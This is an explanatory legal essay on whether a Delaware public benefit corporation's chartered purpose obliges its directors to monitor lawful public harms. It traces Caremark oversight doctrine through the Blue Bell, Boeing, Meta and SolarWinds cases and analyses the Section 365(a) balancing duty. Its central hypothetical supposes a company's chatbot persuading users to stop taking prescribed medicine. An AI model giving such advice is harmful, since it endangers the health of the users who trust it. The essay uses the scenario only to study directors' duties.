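# Whether a public benefit corporation's stated purpose obliges its directors to monitor public harms

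## Directors' duties, public benefit corporations and the open question

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document filed with the state, names one or more public benefits that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Most American states offer some version of the form. Delaware's version matters most here, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have adopted it. Delaware judges also hold directors of any corporation liable if they fail, in bad faith, to monitor the company's conduct. No known decision settles whether, under these two rules together, a PBC's directors could be liable for ignoring harm to the public because its charter promises a public benefit.

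### Delaware law and the board

Delaware supplies the corporate law for much of American business. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, 425,765 corporations were incorporated there in 2025, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Delaware companies also made up nearly 70% of that year's US stock market listings, according to the report. Directors' duties depend on where a company is incorporated, not where it has its offices, so Delaware law governs the directors of a San Francisco company incorporated in Delaware. The Court of Chancery, a specialized business court, hears the disputes, and appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. Courts in other states widely follow Delaware on directors' duties, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practicing lawyers.

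Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company. In practice, the directors appoint and supervise the officers who run it from day to day, and make the largest decisions themselves, such as whether to sell the business. Stockholders elect the directors and can sell their shares, but even a majority stockholder with the votes to replace the whole board has no power to run the company directly.

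A board must follow the statute, the charter and the by-laws, which take precedence in that order. Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which Delaware judges developed case by case and which a charter can loosen only where the statute allows it. A court can therefore find that directors breached these duties even if they complied with every written rule. According to Practical Law, directors have no contract with the company to obey its charter, so the company cannot sue them for breach of contract when they let it violate the charter. They may still breach their fiduciary duties by ignoring the charter, which in a PBC states the public benefit.

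### Care, loyalty and good faith

A fiduciary is someone who controls property for another's benefit and must put that person's interests first. Directors owe two fiduciary duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, a law-school text, describes the duty of care as requiring the care that a reasonably prudent person would use in the same position, including gathering the important information reasonably available before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and in the reasonable belief that they are serving the corporation. Its most familiar breach is self-dealing, such as steering a contract to a relative's firm.

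In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that good faith is a condition of loyalty, rejecting lawyers' earlier description of it as a third duty. The blog post *Delaware Supreme Court on good faith not a stand alone fiduciary duty* (2006) reproduces the passage. A director with no money at stake can therefore be disloyal by acting in bad faith, and liability for failing to oversee the company is liability for disloyalty.

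Bad faith here means conscious disregard of a known duty. A director who forgets to read a safety report is careless, but she acts in bad faith if she knows she ought to read it and decides she would rather not find out what it says. Almost everything that follows depends on this distinction, because Delaware limits what careless directors have to pay.

### How strictly a court checks

Delaware law separates the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, which a judge applies when someone sues. The standard of review is nearly always more forgiving. For example, the duty of care requires directors to use reasonable care, so a director asked to approve a merger should read the merger agreement. But in an ordinary case a judge will find a breach of that duty only if the director was grossly negligent, so a director who skimmed the agreement will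 probably escape liability. Gross negligence in this setting is close to recklessness, as Vice Chancellor (Judge) Cook noted in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

Courts review directors' decisions under three standards. The default is the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a plaintiff rebuts the presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational. Under this rule, directors who study the market and then build a factory are not liable for damages even if the company loses the whole investment. The middle standard, enhanced scrutiny, requires directors to act reasonably in situations that tempt even independent directors, such as the sale of a company. When most of the board has an actual conflict of interest,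 the third standard requires the directors to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

The business judgment rule protects decisions. A board that never considered a subject has made no decision for the rule to protect, which is one reason claims about monitoring fall under a separate doctrine.

Section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute further protects directors by letting a charter include an exculpation clause, which frees them from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo (2020), in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, list what such a clause cannot cover: disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends and improper personal benefits. The clause would protect directors who approved a ruinous purchase after an hour of careless discussion, but not if they knew the purchase was illegal. It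 blocks only money damages, so a court can still order the board to do something or to stop. But a stockholder seeking damages from independent directors for inattention generally has to show that the inattention was deliberate.

The plaintiff is usually a stockholder suing on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, where the claim and any money recovered belong to the corporation. Because the board normally decides whether the corporation sues, the stockholder must first ask it to act or show demand futility, which means that the directors could not judge the request impartially. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), reprinted by Open Casebook, a stockholder of a parking company sued its directors over a $150,000-a-year employment contract for a 75-year-old fellow director who owned 47% of the stock. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the complaint lacked the specific facts needed to excuse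 a demand, and sent the case back so that the plaintiff could amend the complaint. Many derivative suits end at this stage, before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents beyond those obtained in advance.

### Why an ordinary corporation serves outsiders only as a means

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may treat workers, customers and neighbors well, but only as a way to benefit its stockholders. In *In re Trados* (2013), which both Open Casebook and Cook quote at length, the Court of Chancery said that directors must always pursue stockholders' best interest "within legal limits" and may consider everyone else "only instrumentally". The court reasoned that lenders and employees have contracts that fix what the company owes them, while stockholders have a claim on whatever remains and the company can keep their capital indefinitely. The duty of loyalty therefore protects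 stockholders by requiring directors to maximize the company's long-term value.

The rule is less strict in practice than it sounds. A board can raise wages or give to charity only if it expects the company to gain over time, but under the business judgment rule a judge will rarely question that expectation.

A stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to widen the duty in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 case in the Court of Chancery. The stockholder argued that directors should not run one company in ways that damage the rest of the economy, because most stockholders own shares in many companies. The court dismissed the complaint and held that directors owe "firm-specific" duties, which means they serve stockholders as investors in that company, regardless of what else they own. An ordinary board therefore has a duty to consider public harm only when the harm is illegal or threatens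 the company, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the PBC in 2013 to change that starting point. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, Sections 361 to 368 of the corporation statute, requires the charter to identify at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give the example of a company whose purpose is to ensure that schoolchildren get nutritious meals. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect on people or interests other than the stockholders as such, "or reduction of negative effects", so a charter can name avoiding a particular harm as the company's public benefit.

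"B Corp" is a certification from B Lab, a private nonprofit. Companies of any legal form can earn it, so it is distinct from PBC status.

At first, an ordinary corporation needed a supermajority vote of its stockholders to become a PBC, and a PBC needed one to change back. Stockholders of a converting corporation also had a special appraisal right, which let them demand the fair value of their shares in cash. The legislature removed the supermajority requirements and the special appraisal right in 2020 (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*).

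The number of PBCs is hard to establish. More than forty states and the District of Columbia now allow some kind of benefit corporation, and the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) counts close to 7,000 in the 13 jurisdictions with verifiable public records. That figure includes dormant companies. Colorado accounts for more than 3,000 of the total, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. Delaware, which the researchers expect to be one of the main hubs, publishes no searchable list.

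The count of listed PBCs is firmer. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) identified nineteen PBCs that were or had been publicly traded, excluding shell companies formed to make acquisitions. In 2026 the law firm Weil put the number of Delaware PBCs trading or planning to trade at nearly two dozen. The counts cover different groups, so comparing them is a poor way to measure growth. By either count, PBCs are a tiny share of listed companies.

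Companies whose products could injure people on a large scale have chosen to be PBCs, a form in which the public's interests formally count. OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the equity at that point and appoints all of the PBC's directors, according to the Grunin Center. Anthropic is also a PBC. Judges have said very little about what the form requires. Glover and Korn found almost no case law under the PBC subchapter before July 2026, when Cook decided *Drakes Landing*. That case concerned a student lender's rescue financing, not a failure to monitor.

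### The question

Suppose a PBC names the safe development of AI as its benefit and sells a chatbot. Staff learn that the chatbot has persuaded some users to stop taking prescribed medicine. Suppose also that no statute or regulation forbids what the chatbot did or requires the company to track it. The directors know they have no way of hearing about such incidents and choose not to create one.

The open question is whether a PBC's stated purpose, together with the balancing requirement, obliges its directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor harm to the public. If so, directors who consciously fail to try would be acting in bad faith, and so breaching their duty of loyalty, even if the company has broken no other law.

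Directors *may* protect the public. An ordinary board can do so whenever it sees a long-term gain for the company, and a PBC's board can do so even at some cost to the stockholders, since the requirement to balance interests would otherwise mean little. Directors also *must* try to monitor whether the company obeys the law. This is the core of the duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case. *Stone v. Ritter* confirmed that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that a reasonable reporting system exists, although, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) stressed, such claims are rarely easy to prove. If the chatbot's advice had broken a consumer protection statute, the directors' choice not to know would raise a familiar oversight claim and the company's status as a PBC would hardly matter, so the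 open question concerns only lawful harm.

The argument that a duty exists there too has five premises. The first comes from the text of Section 365(a), and the others are open to dispute. Section 365(c) is an obvious obstacle to the fourth, because it provides that a failure to balance does not ordinarily count as bad faith under an exculpation clause. If the fifth premise alone were false, directors would still have to meet a standard of conduct, but nobody could enforce it.

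1. The directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit.
2. Directors cannot balance those interests without information about the harm the company does.
3. Directors who consciously fail to gather that information act in bad faith, even if the company breaks no other law.
4. The statute's protections for PBC directors do not excuse such a failure.
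5. Someone can sue over the failure and obtain a remedy from a court.

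## What the duty of oversight requires

A court would find the chatbot company's directors disloyal only if it treated their choice not to know as bad faith. Delaware judges have spent thirty years deciding when a board's ignorance counts as bad faith, mostly in cases where the company's employees had broken the law.

Directors can breach the duty of oversight in two ways. They may utterly fail to set up any system for bringing problems to the board, or they may have such a system and consciously fail to monitor what it reports. Lawsuits over the first failure can be called no-system claims. Those over the second can be called red-flag claims, because the plaintiff usually relies on red flags, which are warnings that reached the directors and pointed to wrongdoing or serious danger. In both, the plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

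### Caremark and the reporting system

Caremark International was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products to patients whose bills the government paid. Federal law forbids paying for such referrals. In 1994 a grand jury indicted the company, alleging among other things that one Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to public and private parties. Stockholders sued the directors to recover the money for the company.

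*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) required Chancellor Allen to decide only whether a settlement was fair. He approved it, but he also reconsidered an older rule. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not install "a corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoers. Allen read that case narrowly. He reasoned that directors may assume their employees are honest but must still make a good-faith attempt to ensure that a reporting system exists.

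One of his reasons was that the Supreme Court had come to take the board's role more seriously. Another was that federal sentencing guidelines had begun to reward companies that had compliance programs. He also called it an "elementary fact" that a board cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information. The second premise of the argument about PBCs relies on the same reasoning, that a duty to do something implies a duty to obtain the information needed to do it.

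Allen wrote that the reporting system should allow informed judgments about "both the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance", but he mentioned possible liability only for "losses caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". A board that knows nothing about the company's sales therefore falls short of what Allen expected, but the opinion doesn't make its directors liable for that.

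Allen also set a high bar for liability. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith. He thought this demanding test benefited stockholders because it makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards. He called the claims against Caremark's own directors "extremely weak". Lawyers had advised them that the contracts were legal, outside auditors had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls, and a board committee dealt with ethics. The company got new compliance procedures from the settlement but no money.

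### Stone v. Ritter and the move to loyalty

Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care. That made it a poor basis for damages against directors with an exculpation clause, which Caremark's directors had. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark standard and put it under the duty of loyalty.

The stockholders in that case sued fifteen present and former directors of AmSouth, a bank whose employees had violated banking law, arguing that the board's monitoring program was too weak to detect the violations. The court affirmed the dismissal of the suit. Truth on the Market's *Loyal Directors in Delaware* (2007) quotes the central passage, in which the court measured good faith, when there are no red flags, by what directors did to assure that a reasonable reporting system exists. AmSouth had such a system,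 and although it failed to catch the violations, the court refused to equate that bad outcome with bad faith.

The move to loyalty means that an exculpation clause no longer blocks oversight claims, but it also made those claims harder to prove. In 1996 Allen listed as one basis for liability that directors "should have known" of violations. Judges now reject that basis. In *Marchner v. Riley*, Will (2026) dismissed a complaint partly because it described what directors should have recognized instead of giving specific facts showing what they actually knew.

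### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria, a dangerous bacterium, contaminated its products and killed three customers. The company recalled everything it had sold, closed its plants for months and survived on rescue financing that heavily diluted existing stockholders, according to Mondaq (2019). One of those stockholders, Jack Marchand, sued the board. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

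Willkie (2019) lists the allegations that persuaded the court, including that the board had no committee on food safety. JD Supra concludes more broadly that a judge may infer a breach when regular reports to a board contain nothing about an "intrinsically critical" compliance issue, especially one of public health. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) quotes the court's description of food safety as "essential and mission critical". A mission-critical risk is so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it, whatever managers do.

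Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court did not think this answered the complaint, since managers can follow routine rules without the directors ever hearing about safety. This reasoning helps anyone who wants to extend the duty, because the court plainly cared whether the board paid attention to a danger to human life, and not only whether the paperwork was in order. But it gives only limited support, because selling contaminated food is illegal. The central danger and the central legal risk in Blue Bell's case were the same, so the court did not need to say which of them triggered the duty.

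The court held that the allegations, if true, would support an inference of bad faith. It did not find anyone liable, and the case went back for trial. That trial ran from February to March 2026 before Vice Chancellor Cook, the judge in *Drakes Landing*, and was the first Caremark trial to be completed. Blue Bell's former chief executive testified that its leaders regularly reviewed sanitation inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Cook pressed witnesses on what they had known about the danger and seemed especially interested in the US Army's complaints about dirty plants (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns*, 2026). No post-trial ruling has come to light. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable.

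### Boeing, McDonald's and Meta

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss it, and in September 2021 the Court of Chancery let their claim go forward. The case settled within months, before trial, and the company received $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements of a derivative suit ever, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to put at least three people with relevant expertise on its board and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

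In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, though normally only for the part of the business they run. Stockholders of McDonald's had sued its former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and of committing it himself. Under the ruling, a head of human resources must report serious warnings about harassment to his superiors, but he need not look for accounting fraud. A few weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

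Meta's directors came closer to a judgment. Stockholders first sued in 2018, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users. They sought $8 billion, claiming that the board had allowed repeated violations of users' privacy and had overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. In July 2025, as the second day of the trial was about to begin, the parties told Chancellor McCormick that they had settled, according to Reuters' *Meta investors, Zuckerberg reach settlement to end $8 billion trial* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) reported that the amount stayed secret until a court filing in November put it at $190 million. The case created no precedent because nobody ruled on the merits, but it does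 show that directors will agree to a large payment to avoid a ruling.

Delaware's courts also have a reason to be cautious. Some companies have left for Nevada or Texas, complaining that Delaware is too hard on directors. Insurance Journal's *Meta Investors Settlement With Zuckerberg Takes Heat Off Delaware* (2025) observed that the Meta case could have added to the departures. In Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), a Mayer Brown lawyer similarly predicted that a ruling for the Blue Bell stockholders could drive business away from Delaware. These concerns don't show how any judge will decide a case, but they make this an awkward time for a plaintiff to ask for a new kind of oversight liability.

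### How judges infer bad faith

Directors seldom write down that they have decided to ignore a danger, so plaintiffs have to rely on other documents. A Delaware statute lets stockholders inspect some company records before they sue, and they use it to get minutes, committee charters and the slides managers showed the board.

For a no-system claim, the useful evidence is what is missing from the board's papers. If two years of minutes contain nothing about food safety, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it. If there is also no committee, no reporting schedule and no sign that anyone asked about it, the judge may infer that the directors were not trying to monitor it.

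But a board does not have to do much to defeat such an inference. In *Marchner v. Riley*, the investment bank B. Riley had an audit committee that met regularly, outside auditors and outside lawyers. Its auditor had found weaknesses in how management checked the value of investments and in how it disclosed dealings with related parties. Will held that these weaknesses made no difference, because even a flawed system counts as a system and directors have wide discretion over its design.

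According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a plaintiff bringing a red-flag claim must identify a warning that clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, show that directors consciously ignored it, and connect it closely to the harm that followed. The second Boeing case, from August 2026, illustrates how much a board can know without being liable.

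In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken out four bolts to reach defective rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited Boeing and its supplier and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. Stockholders sued again, claiming that the board had ignored "dozens" of red flags.

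By this time the directors had the safety committee that the earlier settlement required. It met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The stockholders drew 95 pages of allegations from reports from these meetings. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, worried that the plaintiffs were turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) found it significant that Zurn had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court and was sitting in her old court for the case.

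Reports in 2022 and 2023 warned directors that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and the 2023 report said that efforts to fix this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. But in Zurn's view, management was working on the problem and there was no sign that the board needed to step in. Other reports covered debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools, but the complaint did not link those problems to the missing bolts.

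The closest call, in my reading of the facts she recites, concerned records of removed parts. 

Workers had not recorded removing the bolts. The board's annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned formal notices from the FAA, which the stockholders argued concerned missing removal records. If the directors had known that, they would have been warned about the failure behind the accident. But the complaint did not show that they knew what the notices were about, and Zurn would not infer it from a later plea agreement.

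*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) contrasts this with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. McCormick let that claim proceed even though the directors had not ignored the warnings. They had allegedly taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they worked out how to replace its revenue. The two outcomes are consistent if the test is whether directors deliberately let lawbreaking continue. Under that test, directors do not breach their duty by responding slowly or badly to a violation, unless they choose to prolong it because it is profitable.

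Most claims fail before trial because judges presume good faith, and the stockholder usually has to overcome that presumption when pleading demand futility, before getting the emails and testimony that a lawsuit would normally produce. Wachtell Lipton (2026) concluded that liability is rare where a company has a monitoring system suited to its main legal obligations and risks, and where board committees receive reports, respond and document what they did. Some claims do survive. In September 2025, a Delaware court declined to dismiss one over drug regulation at the pharmaceutical company Teligent (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). But the duty is one of effort, which a board can show with a committee, scheduled meetings and honest minutes, so extending it to a PBC's named benefit would not by itself require the board to monitor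 that benefit well.

### The limit at business risk

The largest obstacle to that extension is the Court of Chancery's distinction between oversight of compliance with positive law and oversight of business risk. Positive law means the statutes and regulations that bind a company, as opposed to its own goals or good business practice. The court drew the distinction in a 2019 case about the drug developer Clovis Oncology, less than four months after *Marchand*. A later opinion, which Zurn quotes, was blunter: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."

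Judges give two reasons for treating business risk differently from legal violations. First, a court looking back at a loss can rarely tell whether the directors misjudged a risk or were unlucky, and directors who feared a lawsuit after every loss would take too few risks. Second, directors have no discretion to break the law, and a statute gives them clearer guidance than a market forecast does.

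In the leading case, *Citigroup* (2009), stockholders blamed the bank's directors for enormous losses on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit, and pointed to public signs that the housing market was weakening. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. He held that a duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different" from a duty to monitor for illegal conduct, and that enforcing it would gut the business judgment rule. He did not rule out such claims entirely, but said that a plaintiff who alleges that directors failed to see the extent of a business risk faces an extremely high burden.

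Two years later, stockholders of Goldman Sachs argued that its pay system encouraged employees to take excessive risks, and that the directors had failed to oversee the results. Vice Chancellor Glasscock dismissed the suit. He held that legal but risky actions within management's discretion are not red flags. He did not decide whether any enforceable duty to monitor business risk exists, but said that any such duty could not involve a court in judging how much risk a board should have accepted.

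Glasscock returned to the question in 2022, in a case about SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, which passed very little on to the full board. He accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that, unless a statute or regulation requires more, a board deciding how much effort to put into stopping outside criminals is evaluating a business risk. He noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the open question, because it shows that directors may not be liable for failing to monitor a risk even when it is central to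 the company.

The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed that decision in 2023 by order, without a full opinion. In 2025 it also affirmed the dismissal of an oversight suit against the directors of Skechers, the shoe company. The reasoning about business risk in all these cases comes from the Court of Chancery, so the Supreme Court is somewhat freer to revise it.

*Marchner v. Riley* (2026) updated the rule. In 2023 B. Riley helped finance a $2.6 billion buyout of Franchise Group, a company led by Brian Kahn, a friend of B. Riley's founder. B. Riley's directors considered the deal using January projections, although newer and much worse ones had arrived three days earlier. Investigators then linked Kahn to a fraud at another firm, Franchise Group went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. The court held that bad projections, debt downgrades and weak collateral were ordinary business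 risks, and that the directors had hired two law firms once evidence of fraud emerged. It also held that they had no duty to monitor compliance at a separate company.

Will handled the no-system claim differently. The stockholder had alleged that the board lacked adequate controls over credit and investment risk, which are business risks. Will wrote that the system should monitor "material corporate risks and legal compliance", and she rejected the claim because B. Riley had a system. She did not reject it on the ground that oversight covers only positive law, although she describes the doctrine that way elsewhere in the opinion. So the opinion does not hold that a board may have no system for a major business risk.

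Other judicial phrases leave similar room for interpretation. Zurn quotes a definition under which a red flag shows that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". She also quotes a 2024 ruling about the credit bureau TransUnion, in which the court required "legal violations so obvious and material" that ignoring them amounts to bad faith. Under the TransUnion wording, the argument that PBC directors must monitor public harms would fail unless a failure to balance counts as a legal violation. The looser wording helps that argument only a little, because the trauma must be the company's own, so an injury to the public that never harms the company would not qualify.

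These phrases give little basis for predicting how a court would rule, and scholars have proposed both wider and narrower versions of the duty. A case about AI might require a court to settle the duty's scope, but Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026.

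### Ice cream and mortgages

If a food company's board never discusses contamination and customers die, a stockholder's suit should survive a motion to dismiss, as the suit in *Marchand* did. Selling contaminated food is illegal, the danger is central to the business, and the directors can hardly be unaware of it. A bank's directors might instead read a report on its mortgages every month, expect house prices to hold, and lose billions when prices fall. They would have misjudged the market without anyone breaking the law, so a court would dismiss a stockholder's suit over the losses, as the court did in *Citigroup*.

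These two boards differ both in the kind of risk they faced and in whether they tried to monitor it. Illegality alone is not enough to make directors liable. Suppose the food company's directors had studied laboratory results every month but misread a rising bacteria count. The contamination would still be illegal, but after the second Boeing case the suit would probably fail because the directors had tried to monitor the risk.

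Now suppose the bank's directors never ask about mortgages because they would rather not know. (Assume also that no risk-management regulations apply. Real banks must follow them, so a plaintiff would look there first.) Hindsight is less of a concern here, since the directors never weighed the risk and a court would have no judgment to second-guess. Their lawyers would answer that deciding how much to spend on monitoring is a business judgment, as Glasscock held in *SolarWinds*. That answer works for directors who thought monitoring cost too much, but it is less convincing for directors who wanted to avoid the information, and they may be the extreme case Glasscock had in mind.

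None of the decisions above involved such a board. The directors of the chatbot company are in much the same position. No law specifically addresses the harm, and they have not tried to learn about it. The difference is that Section 365(a) requires them to weigh the interests of the people their product affects.

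## What the balancing requirement demands, and whether it requires information about harms

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires the board of a PBC to run the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The first premise of the argument for a duty to monitor public harms restates this requirement. The second premise, that directors cannot balance these interests without information about the harm the company does, is an inference from the requirement. How far that inference holds depends on what balancing means.

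### The wording of the statute

Section 362(a) gives every PBC the purpose of producing a public benefit and of operating "in a responsible and sustainable manner". It also requires balancing but doesn't specify who must do it; Section 365(a) assigns that duty to the board. The Code does not define "responsible" or "sustainable", and neither word appears in Section 365(a), so a stockholder could hardly sue the directors simply for running an unsustainable company. But Section 362(a) introduces the balancing requirement with "To that end", which makes responsible operation part of the reason for balancing. A judge choosing between two readings of "balances" would therefore have some ground for preferring the one that leads companies to operate more responsibly.

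Balancing is compulsory for PBC directors. McDonnell, in *The Corrosion Critique of Benefit Corporations* (2021), identifies three approaches that corporate statutes take to people other than stockholders. Ordinary Delaware corporations follow a "shareholder-only" approach. Many other states have constituency statutes, which allow but do not require directors to give independent weight to the interests of employees or customers. Benefit corporation statutes are "stakeholder-mandatory" because they require directors to consider those interests. Delaware was one of nineteen states without a constituency statute when Lacovara (2011), in *Strange Creatures*, surveyed the field. Its PBC statute therefore moved directors from a rule against putting outsiders' interests ahead of stockholders' to a duty to weigh both.

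Strine (2014) called the result "an enforceable duty" in *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"*. Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, was impatient with scholars who urge ordinary boards to look after everyone. He argued that in ordinary corporations only stockholders have enforceable rights, so only they have much influence over managers. Cook cited the article repeatedly in *Drakes Landing*, so it probably carries more weight than most articles, though it is not a ruling.

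The balancing requirement also covers more than board votes, because Section 365(a) applies to how directors "manage or direct the business and affairs" of the company. Suppose the chatbot company's board approves the product in March and does not discuss it again until December. The directors are still in charge of a business that sells the product in the months between, so on a natural reading they owe the duty to balance throughout, even when no one has asked them to decide anything.

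The Code does not list the people whose interests directors must weigh. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo give employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples, but the Code's phrase "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct" is wide enough to include a neighbor who has never dealt with the company. A board can look up its stockholders in the share register and its named benefit in the charter, but it needs some knowledge of the company's effects to identify the people materially affected. This gives the second premise only limited support, since a chatbot company's board needs no research to realize that the chatbot affects its users.

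### Specific and vague benefits

A company can name almost anything as the "specific" public benefit in its charter, since the examples in Section 362(b) range from artistic to technological benefits. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to choose something narrower than a general promise to do good, but broad enough that they can change their methods without amending the charter. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals rather than the particular lunches it now delivers.

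The interests of everyone the company affects may be too broad to hold directors accountable for, but stockholders can check whether directors are pursuing a specific benefit. If a charter names "reducing deaths from malaria in Malawi", a board that never asks how many people are dying has plainly neglected its job. Directors whose charter names "a healthier world" can present almost any activity, such as a gym discount for staff, as promoting that purpose.

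A vague benefit therefore makes it harder to prove that directors failed to pursue it, but it also makes more kinds of harm relevant. Nearly every injury makes the world less healthy, so a stockholder of the second company could argue that its board must monitor all of them. A court would be unlikely to accept that argument, because no board could monitor every injury. A vague benefit more likely adds little to what directors already owe to the people the company materially affects.

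### Process or results

"Balances" could describe a result. On this reading, a judge would check whether the company struck the right balance, and would have to decide how much profit a board should give up to keep one chatbot user out of the hospital. The Code contains no formula for that decision and does not rank the three interests. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo note that the named benefit has no priority over the other two. Two years before Delaware acted, New York's legislature had considered a bill with a ranking clause that Delaware's statute lacks. Under that bill, which Lacovara examined, the purpose of creating a general public benefit would "control over any inconsistent purpose" of the company.

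The word more plausibly describes how directors should go about their work. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suggest that a stockholder can establish a failure to balance by showing that directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they consciously disregarded it. The stockholder could also challenge a trade-off that no rational person would make. Strine similarly wrote of the board's "good faith balancing", in a passage that Cook quotes. A board that raised prices for poor customers after thinking hard about the effect on them would satisfy this test, and a judge could not overrule it merely because he or she would have kept prices down.

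A duty to weigh interests is weaker for most purposes than a duty to achieve a result, but it requires directors to know more. A board that never asked about the chatbot's medical advice would have met a duty about results as long as the chatbot happened to be harmless. It would still have failed in a duty to weigh the users' interests, because directors who know nothing about an interest have not weighed it.

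Lacovara cites the law professor Dana Brakman Reiser, who suggested a lighter duty, in which the core job of a benefit corporation's directors is still to serve shareholders while "simply considering" its social purposes. Reiser was writing before Delaware had a statute, and the statute's word, "balances", is stronger than "considers". A board that considered its users' health at every meeting but had resolved never to let it affect a decision would not have balanced it. But even under Reiser's lighter standard, directors need to know something about what they are considering.

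### From balancing to information

The simplest argument for the second premise is Chancellor Allen's point in *Caremark* that supervision requires information. The duty of care likewise requires directors to learn the material facts before they make a decision. Section 361 applies the rest of the corporation statute to PBCs except where the special provisions differ, and nothing in those provisions frees directors from the ordinary duty to be informed. Because a PBC's directors must weigh more interests, more facts are material to their decisions. Cook reasoned similarly about the word "informed" in the safe harbor.

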